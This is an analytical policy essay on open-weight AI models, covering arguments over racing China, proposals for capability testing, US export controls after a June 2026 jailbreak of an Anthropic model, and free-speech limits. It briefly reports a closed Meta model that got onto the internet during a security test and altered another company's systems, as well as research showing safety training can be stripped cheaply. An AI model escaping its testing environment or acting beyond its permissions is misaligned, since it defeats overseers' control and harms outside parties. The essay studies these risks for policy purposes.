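Supporters of the beat-China position reply that a lead makes caution possible. Aschenbrenner thinks developers might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their systems. They could do that with a two-year lead and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead they would end up four months behind, so they probably wouldn't pause at all. Anthropic makes a similar argument for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and adds that governments in a close race may be afraid to regulate.

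On this reasoning, publishing frontier weights would be bad for safety as well as for national power, because it would use up time that developers might need. This argument holds only if the leader is willing to give up part of its lead. A long lead over China does not slow the race between American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and another between the superpowers.

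*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) tested this argument in September by proposing to slow progress without halting it, while keeping America ahead. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Trump rejected the idea, as did Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposed any pause that would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If his proposal counts as giving in to China, it is hard to see when the government would agree to use America's lead for safety. A frightening accident might persuade it, but the lead might be smaller by then.

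A large lead is also dangerous. A rival that expects to become defenceless has a reason to attack while it still can. This is the worry behind MAIM, and Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that America will win. America would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology. But China would have to trust that promise just when America was about to become strong enough to break it. Aschenbrenner calls a treaty made before that point "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by cheating. His later deal has a similar problem, although only America would be able to cheat safely.

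### Does fear of China create the race?

Some critics think that talk of a race helps to cause one. Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when leaders persuade the public that something threatens the nation's survival. People then accept measures they would normally reject, and slowing down starts to look like surrender. The other country sees the preparations and makes its own, which seems to confirm the first warning.

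*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the American reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 with the reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, told the Senate that people were calling DeepSeek AI's "Sputnik moment". The comparison should worry supporters of a race. After Sputnik, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles. The United States still built about a thousand, and the Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own force.

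Aschenbrenner's own account gives the critics some support. He wrote in 2024 that the "saving grace" for American security was that the Chinese government probably hadn't grasped the importance of AGI yet. If so, announcing that America must win at all costs was likely to alert it. He expected China to notice anyway as AI companies earned more and built enormous data centres, and he was probably right. But American rhetoric may have more influence on whether China decides to race for superhuman AI than on whether it notices AI.

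The evidence on what China is doing is mixed. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on measures other than how advanced their models are, because of industry constraints and government priorities. The blogger jacquesthibs, in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. But the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, though it didn't call for slowing down.

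American fear probably didn't create Chinese ambition, but it may be making an agreement harder. The United States can protect itself against a capable rival without assuming that China is already racing to build superhuman AI. Publishing weights wouldn't necessarily ease the competition, since a government that wants to win can build on a free American model.

### Beall's two races

Mark Beall told the U.S. House select committee on China in testimony in June 2025 that America is in two AI races. One is a familiar competition with China for commercial, military and political advantage, which Beall wants America to win. The other is the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". He said it "cannot be won – only survived", because a system that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it.

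Beall recommends a different approach to each race. To win the commercial and military race, he would remove bureaucratic obstacles, get AI to American troops quickly, and sell American technology to allies before they turn to Beijing. On superintelligence, he wants a narrow dialogue with China, and perhaps a treaty if each side can verify what the other is doing. In his earlier talk, he also called for spending on AI control on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He warned that confusing the two races "invites catastrophe".

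American diplomacy has moved a little in his direction. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said a new dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). None of this limits how capable either country's models may become, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

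Beall's distinction is useful, but the two races are hard to separate in practice. The same companies compete in both, using the same chips and often the same models. A model that writes software for a bank can also write software for training its successor, so a company that pushes ahead for commercial reasons may bring superintelligence closer without intending to. The clearest difference is between using existing AI more widely, which is mostly part of the commercial race, and building systems that can improve themselves, which is part of the race to superintelligence.

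That suggests promoting ordinary American open-weight models abroad while withholding any that could substantially speed up the creation of superhuman AI. Someone would have to test for that ability before release, but the August framework exempts American open-weight models from government review.

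## The case for deciding by capability

Anyone who wants to promote ordinary open-weight models and withhold dangerous ones needs a way to tell them apart. Supporters of the capability position think neither openness nor secrecy is right in general, so they would test each model and use the results to decide whether to release its weights.

### Objections to the other strategies

Hendrycks and colleagues arrive at a version of this position after rejecting the hands-off, moratorium and monopoly strategies. Supporters of the hands-off strategy say open weights create no real security threat, even in the hands of terrorists, because AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI helps attackers more in biology and critical infrastructure. A virus can spread much faster than anyone can develop a cure, and power and water systems often run on software that nobody has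 updated for years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a moratorium is unrealistic because armed forces want the dangerous abilities and neither side could check that the other had stopped. That objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against the MIRI draft, which came out eight months later and includes inspections and the threat of force.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against seeking an American monopoly because China wouldn't wait for it to succeed. Satellites would easily spot an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have reason to sabotage the project whether it expected America to control the resulting AI or lose control of it. This is a strong argument against a government crash programme, but a much weaker one against the milder view that competing American companies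 should stay ahead.

### The rule on weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, and restrict it if it mainly helps attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. For open weights, they propose an international agreement against releasing models above certain levels of ability, and give the example of a model equivalent to an expert virologist.

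Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing such weights may be far worse than letting a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to use biological weapons. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, worries most about China. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security good enough to stop terrorists and rogue employees. Stopping the best Chinese spies as well could take years and drive out the Chinese researchers American companies depend on.

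The virologist rule is hard to apply because a high test score doesn't show that a model can get a novice through the laboratory work. By early 2025, some models already outscored experts on many virology tests, so a rule based on those scores would have applied from the start. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares expert reports from RAND and the National Academies. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. RAND warned that general-purpose models were quickly approaching expert level, while the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and treated general models as a possible future concern.

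Someone therefore has to design a test for "expert-level virologist" capability. Hendrycks and colleagues want the government involved in testing, since much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. They would make testing mandatory but would not require developers to have a licence. Instead, the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause serious harm. That would give developers a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for the damage a pandemic would cause.

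### Who tests, and what follows a failure

Özcan and colleagues of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose releasing models in tiers. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models could still be open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could use it in a closed environment without getting the weights. Some models might eventually be too dangerous for any tier. The approved downloads are a weak point because a single researcher could undo the restriction by posting the weights online.

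Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, already does something similar voluntarily. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a gradual release, in which customers first use a model through the company's servers, then adapt it there, and get the weights only if the evidence supports releasing them. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company had four outside organisations test them for dangers such as help with weapons and attempts to escape control. It also retrained the models to comply with harmful requests, and found that they still gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models did. The company admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

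The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes using testing to get more models released. The leading companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. A company that prefers to keep its weights closed might want its model to fail, so the evaluators would need to be independent of it.

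Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would admit any sufficiently capable model to the American market, whatever its origin, if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. The government could withdraw a model that failed a later test. An industry body could run the tests, as Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis has suggested, or CAISI could run them with a network of approved auditors. According to the article, China already screens every model offered to its public, though for political content.

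Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that CAISI and allied governments test Chinese models and that NIST turn the results into voluntary standards. The Commerce Department could then use its supply-chain powers to stop American firms from hosting models that performed poorly in the tests. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI, but money alone would not ensure speed. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week, but the results then went unpublished for months.

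These standards would also cover political bias and how easily an attacker can hijack a model. A bank could reasonably ask about both before using a model, but neither shows whether the model could help a terrorist. Tests of refusals don't show this either. One DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, but users could remove those refusals if the American models' weights were public.

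Anthropic's proposal goes furthest towards a legal power to stop a release. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would require large developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then review the developer's conclusions. Amodei wrote that the release of models that fail should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, doesn't let the evaluator block a model, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

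Under the framework, Congress could empower an agency to fine a developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The law could require the agency to go to court first, to prevent abuse. But these remedies apply to a model already released or to the developer's next one, and they would do little about published weights. For open models, the decision has to come before release, which is when Amodei said in July that he wanted the tests.

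The framework also selects developers by size, covering only those that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. This exempts universities and startups, but it would also have exempted DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with less than half that many operations. A company that gives its models away may earn very little from them, however dangerous they are. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense as training gets cheaper.

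| Proposal | Who tests | What the test is for | If a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Government | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Developers may not publish the weights |
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers, using safety institutes' standards | Thresholds for each kind of threat | Approved researchers only, or no access |
| Thinking Machines | The company and outside testers | Added risk beyond existing open models | Access stays at an earlier stage |
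| Manhattan Institute | Independent evaluators | Risk of open release | No scheduled release |
| Just Security, all models | Government or an industry body | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control | Barred from the American market |
| Just Security, Chinese models | CAISI and allies | Security flaws and political bias | Commerce may restrict hosting |
| Anthropic | Developer, then an independent evaluator | Catastrophic risk in four areas | Fines, or limits on current and later models |

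Standards differ on whether a model must be safe in itself or only no worse than what people can already download. A fixed limit would stop an American company from publishing a model that could help make a biological weapon, even if a Chinese company had already published one. The standard that Thinking Machines used would allow publication in that case. This seems fair to the American company, but it lets the least careful developer in the world set the limit for everyone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a capability threshold as "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if one has close substitutes and the other has none.

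### Would the tests protect the biggest companies?

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Sacks and other critics say tougher scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The worry is greatest if the industry runs the tests itself. Under Anthropic's framework, government agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, so companies couldn't choose the most lenient. That would help, as would exempting weaker models, but closed developers would still benefit from any rule that a rival's open model failed to meet.

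That reason doesn't justify exempting every open model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the next version's weights, which would apparently exempt that version from the federal review.

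The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* replies that developers should respond to accidents with closed models by containing them better. It warns against making Washington "the national software-release office". Most of these proposals would cover only the most capable models, though the criticism would be fair if they required review of every model.

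Some members of Congress would give open models no exemption. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill drafted in July, defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying", which seems to cover publishing its weights. In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on their own bill. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, which are close to the risks Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent.

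### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander expects open-weight models to eventually become too dangerous to allow, but he would wait for governments to react to a first, small disaster rather than campaign for restrictions now. In Astral Codex Ten, he points to governments' strong reactions to the September 11 attacks and Covid. If criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, he argues, governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. And if defenders coped better than he expects, waiting would have avoided needlessly giving up the benefits of open weights.

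He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents killed nobody. AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign of trouble might be an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one. Copies of the model would survive the ban that followed, but they would make attackers only about twice as effective. If abilities grow gradually, waiting is therefore less reckless than it sounds.

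Alexander thinks this reasoning fails for a takeover by superhuman AI, which would come without warning and might take researchers years to prepare for. He is less worried that open weights in particular would cause a takeover, because he estimates that closed models are about six months ahead. If their developers had learned to control them, those closed models could help people prepare for a dangerous open one.

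He admits it could also fail for biology if nobody attempted an attack while the improvement grew from twofold to thousandfold. But he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and he thinks hacking alone would alarm governments enough to act.

The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that. The US government responded to AI hacking with a review that tests for hacking, then exempted American open-weight models from the review. A government worried about one danger may do nothing about another. Investigators could also take months to discover that AI had helped with an attack, while developers kept publishing stronger models. Waiting seems reasonable for fraud and ordinary hacking, where losses can be recovered, but much riskier for engineered viruses.

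### Developers who don't take the test

A threshold binds only the developers who agree to it. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without comparable evaluations within weeks after OpenAI tested and released gpt-oss. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices they had proposed, and most met none.

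Anthropic accepts that tests would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from an attack. Until there is such an agreement, access to the American market gives Washington some influence. Moonshot lets people download Kimi K3 for free, but its licence requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access. Losing American hosts could cost Moonshot money.

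That might persuade Moonshot to take a test. It wouldn't affect a developer that didn't need American customers, and it wouldn't stop a terrorist from using an unapproved model. As Amodei says of a ban on Chinese models, people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Rules that bind only American developers could still delay a dangerous ability if an American model had it first.

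### Abilities added after release

A model can also become dangerous after it passes its test. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research in which a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing were enough to remove a model's safety training. People then make new versions of the altered model, which nobody has to test before use. MacCarthy replies that users can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through distillation or further training. But the developer of a closed model may notice customers retraining it on the developer's servers and can cut them off.

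Testers can anticipate some of this by removing the safeguards themselves, as Thinking Machines did. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) allows full release only if the risk is acceptable for both the original model and the altered versions people are likely to make.

The abilities a model might gain after release are harder to anticipate than the loss of its safeguards. Testers can try today's methods of further training, but not methods invented later. Leaving information about dangerous biology out of the training data may help, although a model that reasons well enough might work out the missing information. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that no existing safeguard gives reliable assurance once anyone can modify the weights.

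The sensible response is to set a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones, to leave a margin for improvements after release. Nobody knows how large that margin should be. Too small a margin could allow the release of a model that later becomes dangerous, while too large a margin could block useful models that would never become dangerous.

### Where the four positions part

The release, halt, beat-China and capability positions partly reflect different values, such as how much danger people would accept to stop a few companies or governments from controlling AI. They also depend on five factual questions:

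- Can Washington stop weights from spreading? Many supporters of open release think it can't, so restrictions would burden only Americans. The other positions need at least some restrictions to work.
- How far do open models trail closed ones? A long lag gives people time to test and prepare, while a short one makes withholding any single model less useful.
- Does open release help attackers more than defenders? Nvidia's letter and *Superintelligence Strategy* start from nearly opposite answers.
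- Do American open models strengthen the United States or China? People who want to beat China support openness or secrecy depending on their answer.
- What would the government do when AI becomes superhuman? Alexander's case for waiting relies on officials to act in time, while many supporters of open release fear what officials would do with that power.

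## Can Washington stop weights from spreading?

Washington can probably stop an American company from publishing a model's weights if it acts before the upload. After that, it has almost no legal power over the weights. It has little power over foreign developers at any stage. Congress has not given any agency general power to forbid a release. The government would most likely rely on export controls, as it did when it forced two closed models offline in June 2026.

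### How export controls apply to a file

The Export Administration Regulations cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a controlled item. A company exports it by sending a file to Germany. Releasing it to a foreigner in the United States, such as a German engineer in San Francisco, also counts as an export unless that person is a permanent resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

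The Commerce Department usually controls an item by adding it to a list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). It can act faster by sending a company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for a named export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation usually requires, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Commerce had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

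Neither method normally works on published material. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software or technology from the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Weights that anyone may download and pass on therefore seem to qualify, however dangerous they are. They might not qualify if the developer let everyone download them but prohibited sharing.

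The two exceptions are some encryption software and files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Both stay under export control after publication. The Commerce Department can therefore control a file because of what it does, even when anyone can find it online. It could try to write a similar exception for weights above some level of ability, but it hasn't.

Academic researchers have even more freedom. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, export regulations do not cover the results of fundamental research, even before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. Researchers can also submit to a voluntary government review without losing this status if they follow any limits that result. A university could therefore have a risky model tested without bringing it under export control. A company that trains a model to sell and only later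 decides to publish it has a weaker claim to this status.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Its new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to any other country. Commerce would normally have approved exports to companies from close allies and refused the rest, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

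The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. An open-weight model could do the same, but the framework's new entry on the export control list didn't cover published weights, because published software and technology aren't subject to the export regulations.

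*The Open-Weight Paradox* correctly objects that this left most open-source AI outside the controls, but the computing threshold would have excluded many open models anyway. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 with about 4% of the computing needed to reach the threshold.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced it was rescinding the rule. Holland & Knight (2026) describes Commerce's current position as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Some older chip controls that the rule had moved to a new section are still in force, but the control on weights never took practical effect. When Commerce wanted to restrict a model a year later, it had no working list entry, so it used an is-informed letter.

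### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June someone had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

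The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Commerce now required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it had to "abruptly disable" both models for everyone, including Americans (quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).

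Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and the order's legal basis looked odd. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce had relied partly on a section about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order covered every foreign national, and Commerce didn't explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind. Commerce also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

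The ban on deemed exports created a problem inside Anthropic. Rozenshtein pointed out that the company might need some of its foreign researchers to repair the flaw that worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born, and that such a ban shuts out most of their engineers. That overstates the ban's effect, because many foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents. But losing even a minority of them could slow a repair.

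In late June the government let a few American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That may have contributed to the decision, but the letter wasn't simply a failure, because Commerce also got new commitments from Anthropic.

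### Is answering a prompt an export?

Users of a closed model get its answers, but never its weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that such use probably isn't a "release" of the model's technology, which a deemed export requires. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

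Distillation lets users extract much of a model's ability from its answers, but that seems a weak reason for Commerce to treat the answers as deemed exports. The regulations already cover a similar case in ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. Releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source.

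Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, in which some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might count. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but Commerce restricted the models as a whole. To defend a complete ban on foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers.

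The critics seem to have the better argument. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks the House did so because existing controls hadn't traditionally covered such use. A company sued over the June letter on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the question no longer needed an immediate answer.

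### What a letter could do before publication

Sending a model's weights to a foreigner is much more clearly an export than answering a foreigner's prompt, because anyone who downloads the weights has the model itself. The Commerce Department would therefore have a stronger case against a planned release of weights than it had against Anthropic.

The published exclusion makes the case less certain. Commerce could argue that the weights are subject to the regulations until the company posts them, so posting them without a licence is an illegal export. The company could argue that the regulations let it publish the weights by posting them, and that published weights need no licence. The text doesn't make clear who is right once Commerce has sent a letter. Most companies would probably wait rather than risk criminal penalties to test the question.

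A letter therefore has a good chance of delaying a release, but only if officials know about the danger in time. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the letter arrived. Anthropic could still switch the model off, but if the company had published the weights on Tuesday, a letter on Friday would have achieved almost nothing. Officials may also get less warning about open models, because the August framework exempts American ones from review.

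Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the White House and State Department, anticipated this problem in June, when he told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that he couldn't see how the government could permit an open-source Mythos if it followed the logic of the letter. The August exemption did not follow that logic.

Once the weights are public, the exclusion removes them from Commerce's legal control, and nobody could find every copy anyway. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips at the border, but they can't stop a download. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, notes that controls on digital goods have historically been far less effective than controls on physical ones.

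This limit helps supporters of the capability position and of a halt at least as much as it helps supporters of release, because the first two groups would act before anyone publishes the weights.

Export controls would also do little about Americans who misuse a model. Just Security argues that applying them to open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access. Even with those checks, an American criminal could still download the model. A domestic law that restricted the release of dangerous models, whatever the user's nationality, would address the problem better than an export rule.

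### The First Amendment

Any such law would raise a free-speech question that American courts first faced over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, as if he were exporting arms. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it is published.

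*Bernstein* protects open weights less than people sometimes assume, because the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules before those judges could decide the case. A different appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but also said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

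Weights also differ from the code in those cases. The *Bernstein* panel emphasised that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, and it didn't extend its ruling to all software. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way. But researchers do publish weights to share their findings, and a court might see a ban as an attempt to suppress what a model can tell people. A paper explaining how to train a model has a much clearer claim to protection than the weights do.

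*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. When officials license speech, courts generally expect clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. The June letter would do badly on clear standards. Rozenshtein called it "standardless", and the company had no published test to try to pass.

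The First Amendment mainly helps the release position, because it makes a broad ban on open weights legally risky for the government. A narrow rule has a better chance of surviving in court. If a model had passed a published threshold for helping to make biological weapons, officials could point to a specific danger, and a judge could examine the evidence before the release. A halt would be easier to defend with respect to weights that already exist, because it would mostly forbid training. But MIRI's proposed ban on publishing some AI research would be very hard to defend in an American court.

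### Developers in other countries

An American law can't require a permit from a Chinese company that publishes a model in China. McGuire says the government's approach in June works only if every developer of comparable models is under American jurisdiction and willing to cooperate. Chinese developers meet neither condition.

The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the June letter and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release a response to the letter. Z.ai must have trained the model earlier, so the letter affected at most the timing and the advertising. But the release showed that restricting an American model can give foreign competitors a selling point. The Japanese company Sakana similarly promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

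Under the American "foreign direct product" rules, an item made abroad with certain American technology can need an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) applied this idea to weights that a company trained abroad on controlled chips. But it covered only weights under ECCN 4E091, which excluded published weights, so a foreign company could have escaped the rule by publishing its weights. Even without that exemption, Washington would have had trouble punishing a company with no American staff or property.

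The best practical argument for release is that others will publish weights anyway, though this argument is weaker while an American model is ahead. Washington's limited control over other publishers also gives supporters of a halt a reason to seek a treaty instead of a purely American ban.

### The leverage that remains

Washington can still influence the companies that make models, the businesses that run them and the supply of chips they need. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

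The Entity List restricts what people may supply to a listed company, so it wouldn't by itself make it illegal for an American to download that company's weights. Listing could hurt the company by cutting off chips and other technology, including some made abroad, and it would discourage American businesses from working with the company. Financial sanctions could go further, but Congress has barred presidents from using the usual sanctions law against "informational materials", and at least one litigant has argued that AI models qualify.

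Government purchasing rules are easier to defend in court, because an agency can choose what software it buys. A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, like the one two House committee chairs proposed in November, could persuade many contractors to avoid the models altogether. That might protect government networks, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using them, so purchasing rules do more for people who want the US to beat China than for people worried about terrorism.

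Cloud companies are more useful, because few people own enough hardware to run the largest models. They can check who their customers are, look for signs of an attack and cut off accounts. Stout wants policymakers to abandon export controls on models and look to the firms that provide access instead. Unlike identity checks on downloads, this would leave the weights free to download, so it is compatible with open release. It wouldn't work against a government or a large criminal group with its own computers, and it will work less well as smaller models become more capable.

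If the Senate also passed the Remote Access Security Act, Washington would have more power over hosts. Commerce could then require a licence when a Chinese company rents controlled American chips in another country. That power might have given Commerce a firmer basis for restricting Fable 5. But the regulations would still not cover published weights, so the bill would strengthen control over closed models more than over open ones.

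Controlling chips is Washington's strongest tool, because a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that advanced chips need a licence when they go to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer is in another country. Greenberg Traurig notes that this requirement dates from November 2023 and stayed in force after the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule. McGuire had complained that Chinese companies could get chips through overseas subsidiaries.

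Commerce has also attached conditions to the chips it allows into China. Under a January 2026 rule, an exporter can't send China more than half the total processing power it ships to American customers for use in the United States. The exporter must tell Commerce about intended remote users in China and some other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

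According to Fenwick, the January rule requires exporters to verify that the buyer won't transfer weights trained on the chips to users it hasn't disclosed to Commerce. If Commerce treats publishing weights as a transfer to undisclosed users, a Chinese company that wanted to keep buying the chips might have to keep its model closed. That would give Washington a rare way to influence a foreign release before it happened. It would work only if Chinese companies wanted the chips, and Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Beijing has discouraged its AI companies from buying them.

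The beat-China position benefits most from chip controls, but a halt would also depend on them. The controls also reduce the danger from weights already public, because a group that has downloaded a very large model still needs the hardware to run it. But they work slowly, and a developer that already has enough chips can train and publish its next model even if Washington blocks further shipments.

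## How far open models trail closed ones

The US government can do little about foreign releases, so keeping a strong American model closed only delays the spread of its capabilities until someone else matches it and publishes the weights. Once a closed model can do something dangerous, officials and defenders can expect to have the length of this lag to prepare before an open-weight model can do it too. Most measurements from 2026 put the lag between three and eight months, but they don't all measure the same thing.

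### Counting the days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between an open-weight model and the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

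The length of the lag depends on which start and end dates are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. The lag at release measures how quickly the developer caught up, while the lag on any given day measures how old the best downloadable abilities are.

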